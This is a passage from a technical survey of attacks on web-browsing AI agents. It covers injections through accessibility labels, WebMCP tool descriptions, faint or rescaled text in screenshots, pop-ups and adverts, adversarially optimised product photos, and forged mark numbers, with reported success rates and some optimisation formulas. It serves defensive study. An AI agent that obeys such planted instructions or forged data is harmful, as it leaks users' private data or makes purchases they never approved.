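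These rates are weak evidence of how often the attacks would work on a current commercial agent. GCG needs the model's weights, and the triggers failed on two other small open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The trigger also has to make the model produce a command the agent's software will accept. In the advert attack, that command was a click on element 551, which works only if the banner has that number when the agent loads the page. An advertiser whose banner appears on thousands of sites would struggle to predict the number.

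Johnson and colleagues inserted the triggers into the page portion of the prompt after BrowserGym had processed the HTML, so their results assume that a trigger placed in a real page would reach the model. They suggest hiding a trigger with transparent text or styling. Transparent text would stay in the tree, but `display:none` would normally remove it. They tested only the tree, so their results can't show whether it is easier to attack than HTML.

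If an agent is built on a downloadable model, an attacker can run this search on a private copy. Keeping the model's weights secret makes the search harder but doesn't prevent automated attacks. Johnson and colleagues note that earlier GCG work optimised triggers against several models at once, producing triggers that transferred between models. *AdvAgent* describes an attack generator that learns from its successes and failures against an agent whose weights it can't access, and places the resulting text invisibly in the HTML.

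### Tools that a page declares

WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol) lets a site describe itself to agents more fully than accessibility labels do. The site declares tools, which are functions an agent can call instead of clicking through the page. Each tool has a name, a written description and parameters. The lamp shop might declare one called `cancel_order` that takes an order number. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google's Chrome team announced WebMCP at the company's I/O conference that year. WebMCP is still in trial, and Google (2026) describes it as under active discussion and subject to change.

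Accessibility text can feed directly into these tools. Under the Chromium code change *Provide parameter descriptions*, Chrome takes a parameter's description from the `toolparamdescription` attribute if there is one, otherwise from the text of the field's label, and failing that from the `aria-description` attribute. A misleading label in the accessibility tree can therefore also appear in a tool's parameter description.

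In its security guidance for agent developers, Google (2026) warns of two kinds of attack. A "malicious manifest" is a tool definition with instructions hidden in its name, parameters or description, which a dishonest site owner could write. "Contaminated outputs" come from tools on otherwise trustworthy sites, for instance when a tool returns customer reviews and one contains an injection. Google states that developers can't guarantee safety inside the model, and recommends limits in ordinary code, such as rejecting tool results over a set length, restricting the agent to origins relevant to the task, and asking the user to confirm actions.

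Google also recommends defences that depend on a model's judgement. Developers can mark untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. They can use delimiters, which an attacker may be able to imitate, or Base64 encoding, which avoids this problem but uses about 33% more tokens. A classifier can scan tool descriptions and outputs for injections. A second model, which normally doesn't see the untrusted content, can check whether the planned tool call fits the user's request.

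Some of the guidance relies on the site to label its own tools honestly. Google (2026) asks site developers to mark a tool that returns other people's content with `untrustedContentHint`, one that has serious or irreversible effects with `consequentialHint`, and one that changes nothing with `readOnlyHint`. These hints are useful when an honest site hosts reviews written by dishonest people. Google also tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly state otherwise, but a dishonest site owner could falsify both. If the agent skips confirmation for read-only tools, a shop could mark its purchase tool as read-only so that the agent buys without asking the user. Agent developers would do better to let a site's hints add confirmations but never remove them.

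The recommended lengths don't offer much protection either, because an injection can fit in one sentence. Google suggests at most 500 characters for a tool's description and 150 for a parameter's, to get better results from agents.

An honest site owner can also lose control of the list of tools. Yu and Yeh (2026) describe Mid-Session Tool Injection, in which a third-party script adds a malicious tool during a user's session. A shop that loads another company's advertising or analytics code could expose its customers to this attack even if the shop's own text is accurate.

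Ambiguous tools raise the same difficulty as the lamp page's button. W3C's slides *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* describe a case in which a user only wanted to view a final cart, but the agent misunderstood what the site's tool would do. The slides leave open whether the agent or the site should be accountable. Software can at least compare a mislabelled button's accessible name with the word on the screen, but a tool registered by a script may have nothing on the screen to compare it with.

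### Whether to use what the author wrote

The accessibility tree has strong practical advantages. Kwon and Lee measured averages of 6,116 to 7,158 tokens per tree observation with three models on WebArena, whereas Schiepanski and Piël found many commercial pages whose full HTML exceeded 128,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the pages differ, but it explains why developers prefer the tree. According to Vardanyan, element references also remain stable enough for short sequences of actions and let the model choose a small date in a calendar without estimating its position.

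Wider use of accessibility trees by agents could also help disabled people. A shop that loses sales because agents can't identify its checkout button has a reason to label the button, and the label would also help screen reader users. These users may also notice false labels, since a screen reader may read aloud an instruction to an AI system placed in an `aria-label`. But if sites start writing labels to influence agents, the people who depend on those labels will get worse descriptions of the page.

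How much an agent can rely on the accessibility tree depends on who the attacker is. An attacker who can post only plain-text reviews can't set roles or accessible names, so the tree gives them no more control than a DOM summary would, though their words still reach the model. A site owner can choose the names, set many of the states and leave visible content out of the tree, and an agent that reads only the tree can't check it against an independent view of the page.

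## Screenshots

A screenshot lets an agent check a site owner's labels against the page as displayed, because it shows what the browser has drawn without the markup behind it. An attacker can influence a screenshot-only agent only through what appears on the screen, which rules out many ways to hide content in HTML. But screenshots also let anyone who controls an image on the page get content to the model.

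### From page to pixels to click

The browser first renders the page by applying the style sheets, positioning each element and painting the result as pixels. The agent's software then captures the viewport, the part of the page that fits in the window. Anything further down stays out of the observation until the agent scrolls. The sample code in Google's *Computer use* fixes the viewport's size in advance. Other agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, capture the whole screen. Claude Code first hides the applications that the user hasn't approved.

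Many captures are larger than the model accepts. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains the limits for Claude, which divides an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and turns each patch into one visual token, the image equivalent of a word fragment. An image w pixels wide and h pixels high costs

⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉

tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 1920×1080 screenshot would cost 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. Claude models on the standard tier accept at most 1,568, so the screenshot has to shrink to 1456×819, which costs 1,560 tokens and keeps about 58% of the pixels. Models on the high-resolution tier accept 4,784 tokens and can take the screenshot at full size. Anthropic's API rejects oversized screenshots that come through its browser-use and computer-use tools, so the developer's own software has to shrink them.

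The model outputs an action and a position, such as a click at (728, 410) in the smaller image. The software multiplies both numbers by 1920/1456 to find the same point in the window, about (960, 541). The browser then clicks whatever is there at that moment. Google describes a similar conversion for Gemini.

Shrinking also removes detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 display, which becomes about five pixels wide in a 1280×720 image. Small print shrinks too, so a renewal price that the user can read may be illegible in the screenshot. Recent Claude models can zoom in on part of the screen before clicking, but they must first detect that an area needs a closer look.

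### The lamp page as a screenshot

If the whole desk lamp page fits in the window, the model receives an image with the heading, the seller's photo, the review, the card field with its number, and a button that reads "Cancel". The hidden paragraph and the accessible name "Confirm order" are missing from the image because neither produces pixels. The agent can find the button that an agent with only the tree would miss.

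This helps only if the visible label matches what the button does. A dishonest site owner could label a button "Cancel" and attach a script that places the order. The screenshot would look exactly as the user expects.

Screenshots also omit link addresses, because the browser displays a link's text and keeps its destination in an HTML attribute. A person can hover over "Track your parcel" and read the address in the corner of the browser window. In a screenshot, the link looks the same whether it leads to the courier's site or to a copy of the courier's login page.

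If two pages s and s′ differ only in things the browser doesn't draw, they produce the same screenshot, so Ω(s) = Ω(s′). A screenshot therefore meets the strict definition of a boundary for undrawn content, as long as the agent gets no page text from another source. It blocks the hidden paragraph, but also information the agent could have used to judge a link.

The seller gains the most from the switch to screenshots. The DOM summary and the accessibility tree included the photo only as alternative text, whereas a screenshot gives the model the photo's pixels, all chosen by the seller.

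### Where the user's view and the model's differ

A screenshot shows the model most of what the user sees on the page, but the model and the user can each receive things the other doesn't.

A viewport capture omits some things the user sees. The operating system draws certain dropdown menus on top of the page, so they are missing from the image, and Anthropic warns that an agent that needs one may appear to fail its task. The address bar and permission prompts are also outside the page, so the model doesn't get them unless the software captures the whole screen or supplies the address as text.

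Conversely, a model may read text too faint for a person to notice. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* demonstrated this in October 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser company Brave, put instructions in an image as pale blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model then followed the instructions using the browser's tools.

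Comet may have extracted the words with a separate text-recognition program, but Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell because Comet's code isn't public. If it did, part of the screenshot reached the model as ordinary text, and a filter that checked only the page's HTML would have missed that text. They reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1 and published it on October 21. They gave no success rate, and the attack worked only if the user took the screenshot.

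Faint text matters because low contrast was the most common hiding technique in Khodayari and colleagues' survey of the web. A screenshot removes text that exactly matches its background, but text that is one shade off still leaves a pattern in the pixels. The survey counted both as low contrast, so it doesn't show how many of the low-contrast instructions a screenshot would have removed.

Chaikin and Sahib also tested Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The user only had to ask Fellou to open the attacker's page, because the browser sent the page's content to the model even if the user didn't ask for a summary. Removing content that a person can't see would not have stopped that attack.

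### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Resizing an image can reveal text that wasn't legible before. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions after software shrinks them.

To shrink a picture, software calculates each new pixel from several old ones. The widely used bicubic method takes a weighted average of 16 pixels, in a block of four by four, and some of them count far more than others. An attacker can alter mainly the pixels that count most. At full size the changes are hard to make out against a dark area, but they dominate the smaller picture. If D is the shrinking step, x the original picture and t the small picture the attacker wants the model to receive, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

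D(x + δ) ≈ t

Trail of Bits, a security company, solved this with least squares, which minimises the squared difference between the two sides. In its example, shrinking the picture turned a dark background red, which made black letters visible.

The attacker must know which shrinking method the target uses, and software libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits therefore sent each system test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and worked out the method from the distortions. Its attacks succeeded against Gemini's website, API and command-line tool, among other Gemini interfaces, and against Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark. In the command-line demonstration, the model emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool's connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, approved every action without asking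 the user.

In the command-line attack, the user uploaded the picture directly. A picture on a web page is harder to exploit, because the browser scales it to fit the layout before the agent's software shrinks the whole screenshot. The attacker would have to predict the window size and the display's pixel density as well as the shrinking method. A developer can avoid the second scaling by having the browser render the page at a size the model accepts. The browser may still shrink a large product photo, but any text this revealed would also appear on the user's screen.

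Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling where possible and otherwise showing users the exact image that the model receives. In its advice on accuracy, Anthropic recommends that developers shrink screenshots before sending them. It reports that the choice of downscaling algorithm made no difference to how accurately Claude clicked, so developers can use whichever is convenient. The choice does affect how easily an attacker can plant text, but Trail of Bits warns against relying on the least vulnerable algorithm as a defence.

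### Pop-ups and advertisements

If the user has handed over a task and isn't watching, an attacker doesn't need to hide anything. A pop-up that would make a person suspicious can still fool the agent.

A screenshot doesn't record whether the page, the browser or the operating system drew each part of it. A page can draw a box that looks like a virus warning from the operating system or a login prompt from the browser, with the right fonts and icons. Everything in a viewport capture comes from the page, since real browser prompts are outside it, but the model may not take this into account unless the developer tells it. In a whole-screen capture, real and imitation dialogs can appear side by side, and their pixels may be identical. Trail of Bits' *prompt injection* describes an audit of Comet in which fake security mechanisms were among the techniques that could make the assistant send out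 private Gmail data.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim et al., 2025) measures how often visible instructions work, using 306 test cases on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. In each case, the user gives the agent an ordinary task and the page contains a visible instruction to do something harmful, such as uploading a private file, deleting it, or both. The attacker doesn't know the user's task or how the agent works. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded matched human labels 95% of the time.

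Two of the agents used Anthropic's computer-use software, which works from screenshots and also gives the model access to the computer's files and command line. Their attack success rates, averaged over three runs, varied widely between sites:

| Copied site | How the instruction arrives | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pop-up | 4.4% | 31.7% |
| Booking.com | Pop-up | 12.2% | 36.7% |
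| BBC News | Pop-up | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Messenger | Chat message | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Email | Email | 44.9% | 37.2% |

The attacker's instructions worked better when they looked like part of the user's task. Few people expect a news site to ask for a file from their computer, but emails and messages often contain requests. Cao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task on the email site in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, compared with 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Adding a warning to the agents' instructions had no consistent effect.

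Cao and colleagues also tested six models in Browser Use, an open-source agent framework, and the attack succeeded in 73.7% to 100% of cases on the Amazon copy. The gap cannot be attributed to screenshots, because the Browser Use agents could also read the injected text in the HTML, lacked Anthropic's extra defences and faced a different set of cases. On Messenger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in Browser Use, where the attack succeeded in 16.7% of cases.

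An advertiser has less freedom than someone who can build a whole page. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to text, pictures and a link, with no scripts and no knowledge of the user's task. The attacker claimed that the advert was blocking content the agent needed, and offered a button labelled "Close AD" that was really the advert's link. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the button, since the attacker would control the next page.

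One part of the experiment used screenshot-only agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Wang and colleagues chose 17 tasks that involve the browser's own features, such as adding bookmarks, and 26 that involve websites:

| Model | Clicked the ad, browser tasks | Clicked the ad, website tasks | Completed with no ad, browser tasks | Completed with no ad, website tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
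| GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 8% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 75% | 42% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 47% | 36% | 6% | 4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22% | 24% | 18% | 12% |

The last two columns show that these agents could hardly do the tasks even without an advert, so their click rates are a poor guide to agents that people would use. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate interfaces, completed the most tasks and clicked the advert least. Wang and colleagues suggest that it stays more focused on the task.

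The advert's wording strongly affected how often the model clicked it. When GPT-4o received both a screenshot and the accessibility tree, it clicked a fake close button in 93.5% of runs and a fake virus warning in 20.8%. It never clicked an advert that ordered it to drop its previous instructions, or an ordinary coffee advert. The model was more likely to click an advert that seemed to obstruct its task than one that told it to abandon the task, which is consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding about replies and summaries.

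Shrinking the advert from 8% to 4% of the screen cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 38% when the screenshot had numbered marks. Banner adverts still worked in 77% of runs and sidebar adverts in 81%. General warnings in the agent's prompt about distractions or adverts left the success rate above 92%. A warning that named the "Close AD" button, placed beside the user's goal, lowered it to 57%, but a real developer wouldn't know the attacker's wording in advance.

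Wang and colleagues inserted the adverts into their own test browser, so none had to pass an advertising network's review. The fake close button is a familiar trick in online advertising, so reviewers may already look for it.

### Pixels optimised against the model

A picture can influence a model without containing any words. The attacker makes small changes to its colours, each chosen because it raises the probability of a particular action. With i, T and A again standing for the screenshot, the task and the earlier actions, and a* for the action the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the pixel changes δ that minimise

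−log p(a* | i + δ, T, A)

while keeping every value of δ between −ε and ε. The limit ε keeps the picture looking normal. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so a limit of 16/255 means that no value changes by more than 16 steps. Researchers generally treat changes of this size as hard for a person to notice.

The usual method is projected gradient descent. Software calculates how a small change to each colour value would affect the model's output, adjusts all the values in the direction that helps the attack, trims any change that exceeds the limit and repeats. Johnson and colleagues' text triggers had the same aim, but this search is easier because colours can change in tiny steps, whereas text can change only one whole token at a time. The method still requires the model's weights, or a substitute model that behaves similarly.

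In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker control of one product photo, covering less than 5% of the page's pixels. Their benchmark, VisualWebArena-Adv, contains 200 attacks on a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site, with goals such as making the agent add an item to the basket or misreport its colour. The highest success rates came from attacks through the captioning model that some agents use. Its weights were public, so Wu and colleagues could optimise the photo directly against it. The injection then reached the main model as text, in the caption. These attacks succeeded in 67% of cases against GPT-4V and 31% against GPT-4o.

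In *EnvInjection*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) attacked the screenshot itself with a method they later renamed WebInject. The attacker owns the page or has taken it over. A script reads the colours of the rendered page, adds optimised changes to them and draws the result back onto the page. It keeps the original buttons on top at zero opacity so clicks still work.

The colours a page sends differ slightly from those in the screenshot because the computer adjusts them for each type of monitor. When Wang, Bloch and colleagues ignored this adjustment, the attack never succeeded. They trained a small neural network to imitate the adjustment, included the network in the optimisation, and reached success rates of 96% to 98% on five open models. Success meant that the model produced exactly the chosen action, usually a click at one randomly selected point. Rewording the user's request made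 little difference. However, they optimised each set of changes for a particular page, request and action, so an attacker would need a good guess at what users will ask.

*MIRAGE* assumes that the attacker controls less of the page. The attacker is a seller or advertiser on an honest site who controls one region of about 300×300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280×720 screenshot. An image-generating model redraws the region so that it still looks like a normal picture but makes the agent more likely to take the action the attacker wants. The method then changes pixel values by up to 16/255, but only in the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are least likely to notice. The 16/255 limit doesn't apply to the redrawing. Each picture took about an hour to make.

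In SeeAct's first step, four open models described the attacker's action in 95% to 98% of cases on 163 tasks from saved websites. SeeAct's HTML step reduced this to 70% to 97%. *MIRAGE* also rebuilt WebInject, whose code was unavailable, and found that the same first-step rate was only 34% to 82%. These lower rates cast some doubt on how well WebInject works outside its original tests, though a flaw in the reconstruction could also explain them.

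The evidence that people wouldn't notice a *MIRAGE* picture is weak. Thirty participants compared pairs of screenshots, one from *MIRAGE* and one from another attack, and chose the one that looked malicious. They chose *MIRAGE* in 22 of 300 comparisons. Some of the other attacks used pop-ups or blocks of visible instructions, so the result shows that *MIRAGE* is less obvious than those attacks, but not how often someone would spot it alone on a page. *MIRAGE* also used the user's request, which a real advertiser wouldn't have, to choose its target action.

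| Attack | Access to the model | What the attacker controls | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena-Adv, captioner | Weights of the captioner only | One photo, under 5% of the page | 31% (GPT-4o), 67% (GPT-4V) |
| VisualWebArena-Adv, no captioner | None | One photo, under 5% of the page | 10% (GPT-4o) |
| WebInject | Full weights | The page's code and all its visible pixels | 96–98% (five open models) |
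| MIRAGE | Full weights | One region, about 300×300 pixels | 95–98% for the described action (four open models) |

An attack that often makes the model produce the target text may still rarely cause harm. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed an optimised picture of 700 by 500 pixels on live test pages to make agents built on five open models run commands such as copying a private key. Across 600 cases, the model produced the target text in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the command took effect in 20.3%. UI-TARS produced the text every time but never completed the attack. In a separate test, the picture worked in 11 of 12 trials at the position it was optimised for, and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. An advertiser would therefore have trouble using this attack if the picture moves with the page layout.

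### Small open models and commercial ones

The rates above 90% for optimised pictures all come from open models small enough for researchers to attack on ordinary hardware. The five models in WebInject have between 4 and 11 billion parameters, and in each case the attacker had the weights of the model under attack. None of the WebInject, *MIRAGE* or *AgentHijack* experiments tested whether a picture made for one of these models would work on a closed commercial model. Wang, Bloch and colleagues explain that a transferable attack usually has to work on several substitute models at once, and that they lacked the computing power to develop one.

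In 2024, Wu and colleagues optimised photos against four public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and showed them to agents running GPT-4o. The attack succeeded in 10% of cases when GPT-4o worked from the screenshot without captions, and in 19% when it first captioned each picture. In a simplified test, the attack worked better when the photo filled more of the image and worse when nearby text described the real product. A phone screen filled by one product photo may therefore be riskier than a busy desktop page.

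These results are too old to show how current commercial models would respond, and the later papers don't settle the question. The strongest evidence so far that commercial models are vulnerable comes from attacks using plain visible text, which require no access to weights. Attacks that need weights still matter to people who run agents on open models, which, as *MIRAGE* points out, is cheaper than paying for an API.

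## Numbered marks, and how a choice becomes a click

A model that has decided to click "Cancel" still has to tell the software which button that is. Turning the model's choice into a specific element or screen position is called grounding. A screenshot-only agent does this by giving coordinates, which early vision models did badly. Set-of-mark avoids the problem by putting a number on each element, so the model only has to read and repeat the number.

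### From photographs to web pages

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed the method for photographs in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*. GPT-4V described pictures well but struggled to give accurate coordinates for objects in them. They used segmentation software to divide each picture into regions, such as a dog or a laptop, and drew a number on each region. The model could then answer that the lamp was number 12, and the software could match that number to its region.

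When Yang and colleagues put each number at the centre of its region, some numbers landed on other objects. They therefore worked through the regions from smallest to largest and removed from each one any area that a smaller region had taken. They then placed each number at the point in the remaining area farthest from its edges. If a region was too small to hold its number, they moved the number slightly to the side.

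A web page needs no segmentation, because the browser already knows where each element is. Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VisualWebArena*, adapted the method with a script that gives every element a user can operate a box and a number. Agents of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The software finds the candidates, which are the elements the model may choose from.
2. It gets the position and size of each one.
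3. It draws the numbered boxes and stores a table linking each number to its element.
4. It passes the marked screenshot to the model, often with a text list that uses the same numbers.
5. The model replies with some reasoning and a command, such as "click 2".
6. The software extracts the command, usually by matching a text pattern, and discards the reasoning.
7. It looks up number 2 in its table and clicks that element.

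Systems differ in how they find the elements to mark and what text they supply with the marks. *WebVoyager* (2024) uses element type to choose which elements to mark, and lists each one's text, its type and sometimes its `aria-label`. *Spider2-V* (Cao, Lei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of data-engineering tasks, takes the boxes' positions from the accessibility tree and also writes each box's number into the tree's text.

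Koh and colleagues preferred numbers to coordinates because few models at the time had been trained to locate elements precisely. Many current models can give coordinates, but numbered marks are still used. For example, the agent in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) receives a numbered screenshot and an accessibility tree.

### The lamp page with marks

On the desk lamp page, the marked screenshot and its text list might look like this:

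```
Desk lamp
[photo of the lamp]
Mine started to flicker after a week.
+-#1------------------+
| [saved number]      |
+---------------------+
+-#2-----+
| Cancel |
+--------+

#1 input ""
#2 button "Cancel" aria-label="Confirm order"
```

The hidden paragraph is missing from both the image and the list. The review appears in the image, but the list omits it because it isn't clickable. As in the DOM summary, the model receives both of the button's labels.

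Suppose the model decides to cancel the order and replies "click 2". The software clicks whatever element it stored under 2, regardless of either label. By then, it has already discarded any explanation the model gave for its choice.

The photo has no number here because it isn't a link. On a search results page, each product photo usually links to its product, so a seller's photo would be part of a candidate.

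### What the page can change

The software finds candidates by reading the page's markup, which the site owner controls. If a site builds a working button from a plain container, a rule that looks for button tags may miss it. The prompt in *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, tells the model to use coordinates when an element has no number. A site owner can also add candidates. The transparent form field that Liao and colleagues planted would probably get a number because it is a form field. That might help the agent, since the model would see a numbered box around an apparently empty space.

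The text list restores the labels that a screenshot leaves out. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) measured how much such text helps an attacker. Its pop-ups showed a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click and an "OK" button. In OSWorld, GPT-4-Turbo with numbered marks clicked the pop-up on 91.8% of the steps where one appeared when the alternative text repeated the pop-up's message, and on 68.1% when the alternative text was empty. For GPT-4o in VisualWebArena, the rates were 62.1% and 42.9%. The picture alone was therefore enough for most of the clicks, and the alternative text increased them further.

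The marks themselves also helped the attacker, as the results for different instructions show:

| Instruction in the pop-up | Screenshot only, OSWorld | Set-of-mark, OSWorld | Set-of-mark, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the pop-up's number | Not applicable | 96.1% | 62.1% |
| Click the pop-up's coordinates | 93.3% | 91.8% | 49.3% |
| "Click here" | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Click a random number or position | 11.8% | 13.7% | 4.1% |

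A real attacker often can't predict where a pop-up will appear or what number it will get. This was a serious obstacle with plain screenshots, because the model struggled to work out the pop-up's position. With set-of-mark, the agent's own software numbered the pop-up, so the model only had to read the number. Models that locate elements well don't need this help, so the difference between the two formats has probably narrowed since 2024.

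Crowded pages cause mistakes too. *ProSoftArena* warns in its prompt that a number may belong to a neighbouring element or hide part of the element it labels, and suggests checking the unmarked screenshot. A site owner could make such mistakes more likely by packing small controls together.

If the software adds the marks to the live page before capturing the image, the page's own scripts may be able to read, move or hide them. If the software instead draws the marks on the captured image, the page can't cover or alter them.

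### Counterfeit numbers

A page can also show its own numbers. Suppose the lamp's seller adds a picture of a "See more reviews" button to the photo, with a 2 drawn in the style of the agent's marks. The model might reply "click 2" to see more reviews, and the software would click the real number 2, the order button. The seller can't add an entry to the software's table, so a fake mark can only redirect the click to an element that already has that number. A number missing from the table would produce an error.

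No published experiment appears to have tested counterfeit marks drawn in an image, so this risk is an inference from how set-of-mark works. An attacker could easily copy the mark style of an agent whose prompts are public. One of the prompts in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), the paper that introduced SeeAct, describes the mark as a red box with a white number on a black background at its bottom left corner. Yang and colleagues foresaw an accidental version of the problem and advised against numeric marks on a picture full of numbers, but they left automatic selection of a suitable kind of mark to future work.

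The closest test, reported in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used agents that read a page as a text list of elements with identifiers. The researchers posted a product review containing a fake list entry for a "Read More" button, with the same identifier as the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising the reviews tried to click "Read More" and clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attacker needed only to post a review and predict the identifier, which was possible because the agents numbered elements in order.

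The attack worked against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user to approve the click, but the request didn't name the element, so the user couldn't tell anything was wrong. Antigravity also listed coordinates, and forged coordinates worked too. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gave each element a random identifier that the attacker couldn't guess. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

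Choi and colleagues also gave six commercial models synthetic page lists containing a forged button. The share of cases in which a model returned the forged data ranged from 33.3% (Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to 100% (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini). These percentages are based on few cases, since the whole benchmark had 157 across seven kinds of data. GPT-5.2 still accepted the forged entry in 20% to 53% of cases when it used the wrong brackets or punctuation. A fake mark drawn on the page might therefore not have to match the agent's style exactly, though models may handle images differently.

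Resistance to injected instructions gave little protection against forged data. In a separate test on email, banking and similar tasks, GPT-5.2 without added defences followed injected instructions in 0.2% of attacks but acted on forged data in 49.1%. Forged data, like the false field label in Liao and colleagues' attack, contains no command for the model to refuse.

Random identifiers stopped the attack on page lists when the attacker didn't guess correctly, and they didn't change the models' accuracy on ordinary questions. When the attacker had the right identifier, the success rate returned to between 60% and 100%. The protection therefore depends on keeping the identifiers secret from the attacker. An agent that writes them into the live page could expose them to a dishonest site owner's scripts, but a reviewer who can only post text cannot read them.

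### Steering the choice with a product photo

An attacker who can't forge a number can try to make the model choose the attacker's item. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WebMirage, an attack that does this with small changes to a product photo. The attacker is a seller who controls one picture on a legitimate site and can't alter the page's code or the user's request.

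Position is the main difficulty. A seller doesn't know which products will appear beside the photo or which number the agent's software will assign to it. A picture optimised to produce "click 3" fails when the seller's item is number 5. Han and colleagues therefore rearranged the page during optimisation, moving the photo between the places where it could appear and changing the products around it. For each arrangement they rebuilt the list of candidates and set the target to the photo's current label. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for pixel changes δ that minimise the average, over positions k and neighbouring pictures z, of

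−log p(a*ₖ | i(δ, k, z), Cₖ, T, A)

Here i is the resulting screenshot, Cₖ is the list of candidates, T is the task and A is the earlier actions. The target a*ₖ is the command that selects the attacker's item in that arrangement. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 16/255, as in several of the attacks on screenshots.

The second improvement uses step 6 of the agent's cycle, in which the software keeps only the command from the reply. Han and colleagues analysed each agent's code to find which words in the reply affect the click, and optimised only for those. This shortened the target from an average of 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

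They tested 2,250 tasks, 1,710 on 13 public sites such as Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com, and 540 on VisualWebArena's shop. An attack succeeded only if the browser actually clicked the attacker's item:

| Agent | What the model chooses from | Tasks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena agent | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 540 | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena agent | Screenshot with numbered marks | 540 | 95.8% |
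| SeeAct | Screenshot and labelled choices | 1,710 | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | Screenshot with numbered marks | 1,710 | 85.4% |

Switching from the tree to numbered marks made almost no difference to the attack. In both formats, the model sees the seller's photo and picks from a fixed set of candidates, and the attack targets that choice.

After the wrong click, the agent using SeeAct went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of runs. The other runs nearly always failed because of a login page, a pop-up or a loading error. When the item was visible but irrelevant to the user's request, the picture had little effect, and the agents chose the item in 1.8% to 3.0% of cases.

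The photo's size affected the attack's success more than its position did. In a controlled test, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time when the photo filled 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% of the time when it filled 10%. On the public sites, moving the photo to a position not used during optimisation, or changing its neighbours, lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points.

Three conditions limit how far these rates apply to current products. The attacker had the agent's code and the model's weights while preparing the picture. Han and colleagues tested only older open models with at most 34 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3 Vision and CogVLM, and no closed commercial models. Pictures made for one model still worked in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases on closely related models, such as a newer version, but in only 4.5% to 23.8% of cases on models from other families.

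They also kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the attack, choosing an item other than the attacker's. The rates therefore measure how often the photo overturned a correct choice. They are weak evidence of how often a seller would profit from these agents in practice, since an agent that often fails ordinary tasks may never reach the product page.

The pictures didn't pass through the shops' upload systems either, because Han and colleagues swapped each one inside their own browser to avoid harming real customers. Shops often compress uploaded photos, and in a separate test JPEG compression reduced the average success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%. Three existing defences, which look for injected text, inconsistent captions or risky actions, lowered the rate by at most 5.4 points.

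Random identifiers worked much better against WebMirage but made the agents nearly useless. On SeeAct's retail tasks, they cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 15.9%. The commercial models that Choi and colleagues tested had no trouble with random identifiers, but those models only had to copy the identifiers from text. Han and colleagues' smaller models had to match an unfamiliar six-character code to a picture. A stronger model might be able to do this, but it isn't known whether random identifiers would still protect it.

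### Numbers, identifiers and coordinates

An element identifier works like a mark number, except that the model reads it in text instead of on the image. Numbers, identifiers and coordinates can each go wrong in their own way:

| The model returns | How the click can reach the wrong element |
|---|---|
| A mark number | The model reads a neighbour's number or a counterfeit, or repeats a number from an earlier screenshot |
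| An element identifier | The page's text repeats a real identifier, or the software has reassigned it |
| Coordinates | Another element covers the point, or the layout has moved |

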